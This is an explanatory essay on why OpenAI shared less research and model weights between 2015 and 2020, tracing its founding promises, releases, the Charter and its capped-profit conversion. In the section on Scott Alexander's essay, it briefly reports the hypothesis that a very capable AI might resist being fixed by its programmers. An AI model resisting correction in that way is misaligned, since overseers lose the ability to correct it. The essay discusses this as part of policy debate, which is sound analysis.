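# OpenAI's retreat from open publication, 2018 to 2020, and its capped-profit conversion

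## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and how it published until mid-2018

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), whose founders said they would encourage their researchers to publish. Over the next two and a half years, the nonprofit gave away papers, code, training tools and, in June 2018, a trained language model. By the end of 2020, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a much larger model that the public could not download.

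In March 2019, in the middle of that change, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money and was controlled by the nonprofit. The arrangement is called "capped profit" because an investor's return stops at a fixed multiple of the investment, and anything beyond that goes to the nonprofit.

The obvious explanation for OpenAI's retreat from open publication is that it now had investors to repay. Testing that against the dates requires knowing what OpenAI promised at the start, how firmly, and what it released while it was still only a charity.

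### What a laboratory can share

A machine-learning model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and modify the model. A model is said to have open weights when the laboratory lets anyone download them, whether or not it also publishes its training code and data.

In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, a language model, meaning a program that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI described a way to use it to sort sentences from film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones without further training. The method was to add the word "very" after a sentence and compare the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The more probable word was the right answer about 80% of the time.

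If the group has only the paper, it has to write the program, collect several thousand books and train an equivalent model from the published description. Researchers call this replication. The training took OpenAI a month on eight GPUs, the graphics chips used for most such work. With the code, the group doesn't have to write the program and avoids the small errors that a written description leaves room for, but it still has to do the month of training. With the data, it doesn't have to collect the books. If OpenAI publishes the weights, the group can skip all of this, download a file and try the trick the same afternoon. It can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on its own labelled reviews, and OpenAI cannot take the file back.

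With an API (application programming interface), the model stays on the owner's servers. The group sends in a sentence and gets the model's output back. The owner can charge for each request, watch for misuse, replace the model or end the group's access. Even the trick with "very" works only if the owner returns the model's probabilities along with its text.

Environments mattered a great deal to OpenAI's early work. An environment is a simulated task or game in which a learning agent practises by trial and error and collects a score. Someone who downloads one gets the problem and the scoring but still has to build an agent that can solve it.

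### The founding documents, and how far they bound OpenAI

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December with a short statement signed by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director. They described a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that patents, "if any", would be "shared with the world". The commitment on patents is firmer than the one on publishing, since researchers who are encouraged to publish can still decide not to. The statement contains nothing about data, environments or trained weights.

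The founders also warned that AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but they did not say that this should affect what OpenAI published. They announced that funders had committed $1 billion, and said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, so they do not seem to have thought that money would soon be a problem.

The statement, a blog post, set a public expectation. Elon Musk, one of the two co-chairs in 2015, later went to court over whether anyone could enforce it.

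The certificate of incorporation carried more legal weight. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the announcement, and sent a copy to California's charity registry with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate's third article defines the corporation's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The certificate also states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

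*MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), an agreement from OpenAI's restructuring a decade later, gives the Attorney General primary responsibility for ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation. But it is hard to see what would have breached the open-source clause. "Seek to" requires only an effort, and the certificate contains no test for when open-sourcing is "applicable". Other clauses in the certificate, which are standard for a charity, are firmer. The corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a private person.

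The directors could also vote to change the text. The bylaws of January 2016 make the directors the only members of the corporation and give the members a vote on any amendment to the certificate. (The certificate itself rules out having members at all. Either way, the power sat with the board.)

OpenAI made its plainest promise in its application for tax exemption, filed in September 2016 and approved that November. The Associated Press, in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, quoted the application, in which OpenAI promised to release its results regularly and to share its software "with the world under open source software licenses", without the qualifier "when applicable". OpenAI also told the tax authorities that it planned no commercial products or joint ventures with for-profit organisations, and that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual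 property it developed. As the owner, it would remain free to release one version of a program under an open licence and withhold the next.

Even this promise described plans, which may change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer for nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change has to report this in its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI did so. But the wording of those returns is a poor guide to conduct. The software developer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's annual filings and found the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return still there in 2020 and 2021, after OpenAI LP had taken on investors.

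On an undated "About" page from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", and said in the same sentence that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Dice's *OpenAI Bot Conquers Humans at 'Dota 2'* (2017) quoted the passage on 15 August 2017, so OpenAI had published it at least eighteen months before it announced OpenAI LP. Secrecy on safety grounds was therefore part of OpenAI's public position well before the company had investors. This supports the safety account of what came later, but only modestly, because a forecast of long-term secrecy gives little indication of which model OpenAI would hold back, or when.

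### What OpenAI released from 2016 to June 2018

OpenAI's first large release was Gym, in April 2016, for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers had trouble comparing results because small differences in how they defined a task's rewards or permitted actions could make it much harder or easier. OpenAI offered a common set of environments, from Atari games and Go on a small board to simulated robots, and a website for uploading results. Each environment had a version number that changed whenever the environment did, so that old scores stayed comparable.

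In Gym, the agent receives the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The accompanying paper, *OpenAI Gym* (2016), states that Gym includes no agent class, so users had to supply their own learner. The robot tasks also needed MuJoCo, a proprietary physics engine that OpenAI did not own and could not give away.

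OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), released on 5 December, was a far more ambitious collection. It could turn any ordinary computer program into an environment in which the agent saw the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. The release included 1,000 Flash games (only 100 of them with a reward function, which an agent needs to learn from a score), 80 small browser tasks and a starter agent that learned to play Pong well in about an hour. OpenAI had secured permission from Electronic Arts, Microsoft Studios, Valve and others to use many commercial games. It promised to release the tools for adding new environments and a large dataset of recorded human play later.

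Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI that the effort put into Universe suggested to him that AI's "new strategic battleground is about environments and computation", and no longer about fixed datasets. If he was right, OpenAI had just given its rivals environments, one of the two things that mattered most, but it could hardly give them the computation as well. OpenAI said in the Universe post that it could connect a single agent to hundreds of environments at once on its own cluster, and few people who downloaded the software would have had anything like that.

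In May 2017 OpenAI began to publish Baselines, its own working versions of reinforcement-learning algorithms that others had described in papers (OpenAI, 2017). The first batch contained the well-known algorithm DQN and three variants. OpenAI's reason was that published results were hard to reproduce, because performance was noisy, bugs were subtle, and many papers left out tricks that the method needed. Outside researchers used the code to check claims across the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* used Baselines implementations for most of its experiments, and tested them in Gym environments, to find out how far reported results depend on things like settings and random starting points.

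OpenAI made its most complete release of the period on 11 June 2018, when it gave away GPT-1 and presented it in the post *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on small labelled datasets for particular tasks such as answering exam questions. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that the model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. It scored 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, against 77.6% for the previous best.

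The paper contained enough detail for a competent group to attempt a replication: the dataset (BooksCorpus), the number of layers (12), the size of each layer, the learning rate, the batch size and so on. The cost was modest. OpenAI worked out the compute, meaning the total amount of arithmetic, like this:

8 GPUs × 30 days × 12 trillion operations per second × about one third utilisation ≈ 0.96 petaflop/s-days

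A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total is roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI listed the month of training among the drawbacks of its approach and said it was releasing the model's weights "so others can avoid it".

OpenAI created the repository for "code and model" on the day of the announcement, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/finetune-transformer-lm*, an entry in an index of open-source software. It released the 404-megabyte repository under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the contents. Hugging Face, then a young company, rewrote the model for a different programming library and added a script for importing OpenAI's weights, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch implementation of OpenAI's Finetuned Transformer Language Model*. Indico, a software firm, bundled the same weights into a product that let users adapt the model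 with a few lines of code, according to its *Finetune documentation*.

Publishing the weights went further than the founding statement, in which Brockman and Sutskever had spoken of papers, blog posts and code. That cuts both ways. Holding back weights later on would break with what OpenAI had been doing, but it would not clearly break the words of 2015. (The tax application is a harder case, and turns on whether a file of weights counts as "software".)

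OpenAI did not release everything, even in these years. On 11 August 2017 it announced, in OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), a bot that had beaten top professionals in one-on-one matches of that video game after learning entirely by playing against itself. Four days later Dice noted that OpenAI had not open-sourced the bot. Four days is very little time to prepare code, so this shows at most that OpenAI did not automatically release code with a result. The GPT-1 code release was also incomplete. SourceForge's *finetune-transformer-lm*, a page on a mirror of the repository, describes a minimal codebase for the fine-tuning stage, built around reproducing the story-ending result. Anyone who wanted to repeat the month of initial training would have had to write that code from the paper, though few people needed to because the weights were available.

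### Three explanations for the later retreat

According to the structure explanation, OpenAI published less because it had become a company with investors to repay. If so, we would expect it to start withholding things customers would pay for after the March 2019 conversion, while still releasing environments and research papers with no commercial value. But if OpenAI's leaders already expected to need investors, they might have started guarding products before OpenAI LP existed. This possibility makes the history of the for-profit plans important, and it also makes the explanation harder to refute.

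According to the safety explanation, OpenAI published less because it feared misuse or the spread of dangerous capabilities, and its legal form was irrelevant. If this is right, we would expect OpenAI to withhold models that can do harm, release harmless ones even if they would sell, and release withheld models when no harm appears. A natural way to do this is staged release, publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. A model withheld for years, with no sign of harm and with similar models freely available elsewhere, would be evidence against this explanation.

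The competition-and-cost explanation is that OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of its rivals and pay for increasingly large training runs, and would have wanted both even as a charity. If so, OpenAI would withhold only what rivals could not easily replicate, since hiding something they could rebuild in a month gives no advantage. GPT-1 was easy to replicate, and OpenAI released it freely. But in its post about GPT-1, OpenAI wrote that there was "significant room for improvement" from using more compute and data, which meant that later models would cost more to train and be harder to copy.

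Universe does not fit this last account well. It took a lot of work and required permission from many game companies, and one OpenAI employee thought environments were strategic, yet OpenAI released it anyway. One plausible explanation is that a benchmark becomes more valuable when everybody uses it, and that the release also helped OpenAI recruit (the post included an invitation to apply for jobs). But if a laboratory in a race may still give away strategic work that was hard to produce, then difficulty and strategic value alone do not predict which releases OpenAI would stop.

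A large language model fits all three descriptions: it can earn money, it can produce spam and propaganda, and it is expensive to copy. We can therefore infer almost nothing about OpenAI's reason for withholding one from the decision alone. More useful evidence would be the timing, what else OpenAI released or withheld in the same months, and whether it later changed its mind.

OpenAI's stated reasons also deserve some caution. When it declined to release the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it cited "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). That may well have been sincere, but safety was the one reason OpenAI could give without contradicting itself, because by August 2017 it had publicly ruled out secrecy for private benefit and allowed it on safety grounds. OpenAI could therefore be expected to cite safety even if the structure explanation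 or the competition-and-cost explanation were correct.

### Structural events and release decisions, 2015 to 2020

| Date | Structure and deals | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2015 | Incorporation of the nonprofit in Delaware | |
| 11 December 2015 | Public launch of the nonprofit | Founding statement on papers, code and patents |
| April 2016 | | Gym: environments and code |
| 3 November 2016 | Federal tax exemption for the nonprofit | |
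| 5 December 2016 | | Universe: environments, code and a starter agent |
| 24 May 2017 | | Baselines: code for learning algorithms |
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | |
| 11 June 2018 | | GPT-1: paper, code and weights |
| 14 February 2019 | | GPT-2: a much smaller version only |
| March 2019 | Launch of OpenAI LP | |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's first investment | |
| November 2019 | | GPT-2: full weights |
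| May 2020 | | GPT-3: paper without weights |
| June 2020 | | GPT-3: access through an API |
| September 2020 | Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 | |

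## The emails of January 2016 about sharing less

OpenAI's "About" page, which warned of secrecy on safety grounds, was online by August 2017. Its leaders had privately reached a similar view by 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, in an email exchange that lasted about an hour.

Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google owned, started the exchange by congratulating Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He then wrote that open-sourcing AI, which Musk and others had praised in interviews, was no "panacea" for safety and might well make the world more dangerous. He linked to a blog post, "Should AI Be Open?", and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The sender's name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, but the version from the trial names Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter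 that reprints court documents, published that version in its issue *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

Six minutes later Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman, the other co-chair. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. The published chain ends there and includes no reply to Hassabis.

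Hassabis was not neutral. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman proposed that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. On launch day, he warned that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". But the case against openness has to be judged on the essay, which Hassabis did not write.

### Alexander's argument

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex, in response to the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman. In the interview, Altman went much further than the founding statement, which only encouraged researchers to publish. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said, and he expected this to include AI that surpassed human intelligence. When Levy asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil",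 Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would keep the occasional bad actor in check.

Alexander worried more about careless developers than evil ones. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

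Altman answered that other people's AIs would contain the damage. Alexander replied that there might be no time for this if AI went through a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly animal-level to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. He argued that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suggested that perhaps the hard design work is finished well below the human level, and the rest only requires adding more simulated neurons.

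He also doubted that anyone would control such a system. Programs rarely work as intended at first, and programmers fix them by trial and error. A very capable AI might resist being fixed, and tests on a weak version would be a poor guide to how a strong one would behave.

Alexander conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, "OpenAI's model makes the most sense", since the main worry is then who owns the AIs. His argument therefore depends on the fast jump, and his evidence for that is an analogy with natural selection, which can't establish how AI engineering would progress. It also depends on safe AI taking longer to build than unsafe AI, because otherwise Dr. Amoral would gain nothing by being careless.

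Alexander mentioned in passing that Dr. Amoral had a supercomputer. Sutskever made the assumption explicit when he summarised the essay for Musk, writing that the danger came from "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". Almost nobody who might download a paper fits that description, but some large companies and governments do. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing, and that large computer clusters mattered less. On that view, a laboratory that publishes its work gives a rich and careless rival the ideas it needs. If computing power is scarcer than ideas, publishing the science is less dangerous, though publishing trained weights would still let the recipient skip the training.

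Bill Hibbard, who was campaigning for transparency in AI, addressed takeoff speed and computing resources in his reply to the essay. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) said he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Those projects are also the most likely to have Dr. Amoral's supercomputer, and secrecy at OpenAI would not expose them.

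The essay also assumes that the careful team is ahead, which OpenAI was not. Musk told its staff on launch day that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". A laboratory that is behind has no lead to give away, but it can still help others catch up. A later forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected that by sharing results, OpenAI was making it easier to create more close competitors to DeepMind, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

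### Bostrom on starting open and closing later

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander had recommended to his readers, gave the question a much fuller treatment that same year. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, concluded that more openness would probably do good in the near term, mainly by spreading useful techniques. His worry was about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. (Hassabis is among the people he thanked for comments on the published version.)

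Suppose making such a system safe takes six months after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the lead may be only a few weeks, and a developer that skips the work overtakes one that stops to do it. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. This argument requires only a close race and a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance, so it doesn't depend on Alexander's jump from cow to superhuman in a month.

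Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would restrain one another, as Altman hoped. If laboratories all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. He also noted that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

Openness would, however, make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. A footnote contains a toy model of how secrecy affects small groups. An AI requires k key ideas, and each idea arrives at a rate r per researcher per year. If everyone works in secret for y years, the chances of finding any one idea are:

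lone researcher: p = 1 − e^(−ry)

group of n researchers: q = 1 − e^(−rny)

Building the AI requires all k ideas, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, where q and p are their chances of finding each idea. If ry is 0.1, p is 9.5% and q is 63% for a group of ten. The group is then about 6.6 times as likely to build the AI if it takes one idea, and about 13,000 times as likely if it takes five. If all but one of the ideas are public, the group's advantage is roughly proportional to its size.

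Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and he didn't apply it to OpenAI. But it suggests a competitive reason for a small newcomer facing Google to want everyone in the field to publish, and perhaps to want this less once it had grown. OpenAI's own publications would help it compete only if they encouraged others to publish too.

Bostrom considered the same plan that Sutskever had described to Musk. A project could start open, when sharing has few drawbacks and rivals would eventually learn most of the material anyway, and close "at the appropriate time". But this gives up much of the point of being open. If a laboratory can reverse its policy, Bostrom wrote, the policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Outsiders have to trust the laboratory to share the benefits later and cannot force it to.

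Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrated power.

### Two reasons in one reply

Sutskever began his reply by arguing that open-sourcing everything would help the unscrupulous if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. In the next sentence he dropped those conditions and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as advanced AI drew nearer. He wrote that OpenAI's name meant everyone should "benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

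He seems to have used "AI" to mean roughly what people now call AGI, artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. In his February email he wrote that "we can't build AI today", which makes no sense if the word covers the image classifiers and game-playing programs that already existed. He gave no date, named no model and offered no test for being close, even though a laboratory making any progress is always getting closer.

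The safety reason is compatible with an honest promise, since a person can sincerely intend to publish and to stop if publishing becomes dangerous. The founders had discussed such limits before the launch. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan that included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These emails are harder to reconcile with what Altman told Levy, which allowed for no exceptions.

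In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The draft does not mention recruitment. Musk approved it.

Recruitment was a less comfortable reason for openness. OpenAI had offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, which it raised by $100,000 the day after the launch. According to an email from Brockman in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Facebook's AI laboratory had made one of them, Wojciech, a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI could not match that in cash, but it could offer researchers the freedom to publish. Bostrom explained that they would value this freedom because published work builds a reputation, and the most capable young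 researchers have the most to gain from one. He counted this as a reason for openness "quite independent of any altruistic concern".

OpenAI went on to release a great deal, and Sutskever may have had other reasons to share that he left out of a quick email, so the promise of openness was not necessarily a lie. But someone who turned down a larger salary to work in the open would have wanted to know that the research director saw openness as a strategy for the short and possibly medium term.

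If safety was the decisive reason, OpenAI would be expected to share less as its systems became more dangerous. If recruitment was, OpenAI could share less once it had other ways to attract people, such as a famous name, better computers or a share in the profits. A charity can't offer a share in its profits, so the move to a for-profit structure could have made openness less necessary even if no investor asked for secrecy.

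The email is better evidence for the safety explanation than anything OpenAI said in public, because Sutskever was writing to three colleagues and was frank enough to mention recruitment as well. He wrote it more than three years before OpenAI LP existed, so the duty to repay its investors cannot explain why he expected to share less. That duty could still explain when OpenAI became less open, and by how much.

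### How OpenAI and its critics use the email

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024, days after Musk sued, as proof that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the main text of the post, OpenAI started the quotation after the sentence about a hard takeoff and ended it just before the words about recruitment. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) repeated the shortened version. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk about the "Yup", according to live coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

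Musk's one-word reply, sent within five minutes, is weak evidence on its own. It is unclear whether he was agreeing with the whole email or only with the summary of the essay. But he also accepted Altman's plan in June 2015 and Brockman's answer to Wired in March 2016, and both allowed for withholding some work. Together, the three replies make it hard to believe that Musk expected OpenAI to publish everything forever.

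This is awkward for Musk's own complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported his claim that he donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Other donors would have a better case that OpenAI misled them, because those outside the email chain had only the public statements to go on unless somebody told them privately. By OpenAI's count, other donors gave more than $90 million, while Musk gave less than $45 million.

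Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That may be true, but Altman had said something very similar publicly in a joint interview with Musk, so if the public was misled, Musk had a part in it.

If Musk agreed only that OpenAI need not open-source AGI, as OpenAI reads the email, then he did not agree to the withholding of GPT-2 in 2019, which nobody at OpenAI presented as AGI. OpenAI also cited malicious applications of a model that already existed, whereas Sutskever had worried that a careless developer with enough hardware could set off a hard takeoff.

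## The Charter of April 2018 and its warning about publishing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles for building AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter has four parts, on spreading the benefits of AGI, safety, technical leadership and cooperation. At the end of the part on cooperation, OpenAI told the public that it expected to share less over time, which is roughly what Sutskever had told Musk two years earlier.

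In the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to providing "public goods" that would help society on the way to AGI. At the time, this included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

OpenAI did not define "traditional publishing", which could mean papers alone or also code and weights. It gave no date, no test for when a concern is serious enough, and no indication of who would decide. The Charter also omits the formal processes for secrecy and the promise not to use secrecy for private benefit, both of which were on OpenAI's earlier "About" page. These omissions may not have been deliberate, since the Charter is only one page long, but it contains no rule against commercial secrecy.

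The warning had no immediate effect. Two months later OpenAI gave away GPT-1, weights included.

### The report on malicious use

The most likely source of the Charter's concern about "security" is a report published that February. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm, and what researchers could do about it. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, three of its 26 authors, worked at OpenAI. OpenAI did not cite the report in the Charter, but Clark presented the two together to Congress that April. The report is not a statement of OpenAI's policy, since it grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and its authors acknowledged many disagreements among themselves.

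The report defined malicious use "loosely", as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, in which a system does harm that nobody intended, and races in which well-meaning laboratories neglect safety. Those were the main dangers in Alexander's essay and Sutskever's email. The report therefore gave a separate reason for publishing less, which applies to much weaker systems.

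One of its main examples is spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to the victim. The attacker has to choose someone worth robbing, find out who their friends and colleagues are, and write something one of them might plausibly send. This takes skilled labour, so many fraudsters send crude messages to huge numbers of people instead. If software can do the research and the writing, they can send tailored messages to huge numbers of people, and the attack becomes possible for people who couldn't have managed it before, perhaps because they don't speak the victim's language.

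The danger that publication adds depends on how fast AI research spreads, and Brundage and colleagues thought it spread very fast. Powerful computers and drones can be costly, but software and scientific findings are much easier to get. Researchers often publish source code with their papers, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues expected that it would be hard to limit the spread of a particular development, even if doing so proved desirable.

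This argument can support either publishing or withholding. A published tool reaches criminals quickly, but if outsiders can rebuild an unpublished one in a few weeks, withholding it gains only those few weeks. The paper accepted that restricting code would not fully stop determined and well-funded attackers, who could steal it. It described careful disclosure, combined with better security and better-informed policymakers, as more likely to reduce the risk from less capable attackers. In his email, Sutskever feared someone with an overwhelming amount of hardware, who would be among the hardest to stop with these measures.

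The paper left open whether it might be right to "abstain from or merely delay publishing of some findings" for security reasons. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in important software normally tells the developers first and publishes once they have had time to fix it. The comparison is imperfect, because a software flaw usually has a fix, and there may be none for a program that writes convincing lies. The paper described possible institutions that would hold AI results back until safety measures or secure ways of deploying them were ready, while letting the researchers keep the credit for being first.

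They also pointed out that openness comes in degrees, and that sharing less hinders criminals but also slows honest researchers. They gave software that imitates a particular person's voice as an example of something that might be too risky to publish in full.

One idea in the report, "central access licensing", closely resembles how OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Customers get something like an API instead of the code. The provider can forbid malicious use in its terms, limit how fast anyone may use the service, and impose costs that make mass phishing uneconomical. Companies already offered image recognition in this way. The report also lists drawbacks. Honest researchers would lose access to the underlying technology, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. Power would also become concentrated in the few organisations that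 ran the services, which some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat from AI.

A laboratory that adopted central access for safety reasons would look much like one that adopted it to make money. The paper seems to address this kind of problem. It said that AI researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so for reasons of intellectual property, and it warned against using misuse as an excuse when "the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It also called for anyone who borrowed secrecy practices from other fields to state their reasons publicly, so that others could evaluate them. The Charter's stated reason, "safety and security", is too vague for that, though in April 2018 OpenAI had only predicted restrictions, not imposed them.

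### What Clark told Congress

Clark, by then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. Much of *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) concerns jobs, education and the measurement of AI progress, but its section on ethical norms is relevant to openness.

His main example was deepfakes, videos in which software had put a celebrity's face on an actor in a pornographic film. He warned that people could do the same to a politician. He argued that traditional controls did not seem to apply to such software, because it spreads widely, runs on standard computers and has developers all over the world. The developers' own norms would have to change. He wanted them to "think twice" before publishing anything that others could easily use for harm, and to look at their work as an attacker would.

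Thinking twice is a weaker demand than withholding, and Clark asked Congress for more dialogue rather than limits on publication. He also offered to help run a workshop in Washington on malicious use. But he expected that conventions agreed among researchers could later "become templates for law". He also complained that the companies developing self-driving cars were keeping their performance figures secret as proprietary data, so outsiders did not know how fast the technology was improving.

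Clark attached the Charter's principles to his testimony. His copy of the passage on publishing matches the one on OpenAI's website word for word, so OpenAI did not rewrite it later. Clark said the Charter committed OpenAI to its principles, and he wanted it to be easier for other companies to make similar public commitments.

### Money and the cutting edge

In the Charter, OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. But two other passages could also support a commercial reason. OpenAI wrote in the section on benefits that it expected to have to "marshal substantial resources", and in the section on technical leadership that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A laboratory that has to raise money and stay ahead has an obvious interest in keeping its best results from competitors.

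OpenAI did not draw that conclusion, and parts of the Charter point the other way. OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. It also promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a striking promise for an organisation that wanted to lead, but it would apply only when another project was close to AGI, so in 2018 it did not oblige OpenAI to share anything with Google.

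OpenAI did need money. The nonprofit's total expenses rose from $11.2 million in 2016 to $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database entry on its tax returns. Most of the increase went on computing. The nonprofit spent $2.3 million on cloud computing in 2016, according to data from that year's return published by Siviq, a website about nonprofits' finances, and $30.6 million in 2018, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Cloud computing's share of total expenses rose from 21% to 59% over those two years.

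The 2018 return also records total donations of $96.9 million over three years, less than a tenth of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced in 2015. The nonprofit ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million. OpenAI's leaders did not have the full-year figures when they published the Charter in April, but they could see the trend in costs.

OpenAI was still a charity with no investors to repay when all of this happened. This supports the cost part of the explanation that competition and cost led OpenAI to publish less. Cost also helps to explain why OpenAI wanted investors, so the capped-profit structure and the secrecy could share a cause without one producing the other.

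### The sentence missing from the tax returns

OpenAI also changed how it described its attitude to openness in its tax filings, though much less visibly. It made its strongest statement in its 2016 application for tax exemption, where, the Associated Press reported, it said it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis". That is hard to reconcile with publishing less, and harder still with sharing some results only with trusted groups, both ideas in the malicious-use report.

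In the mission statement in its annual charity returns for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community", and that "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that this sentence was missing from the 2018 return. Siviq's data from that return confirm the deletion.

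Charities complete these forms long after the year they cover, so the deletion from the 2018 return does not prove that OpenAI gave up the aim in 2018, the year of the Charter. OpenAI cannot have completed the 2017 return, which still had the sentence, before January 2018. Its chief operating officer signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019, eight months after the announcement of OpenAI LP and four months after Microsoft's first investment. The deletion could date from almost any time between those dates, and either the Charter or the new company might have prompted it.

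The wording of the returns also lagged far behind events. OpenAI adopted the Charter's mission, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", only in its return for 2024, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Altman signed more than seven years after the Charter. The return signed in November 2019 kept the outdated phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return, even though somebody had removed the sentence about openness. That removal looks deliberate, but we can't tell the reason from it.

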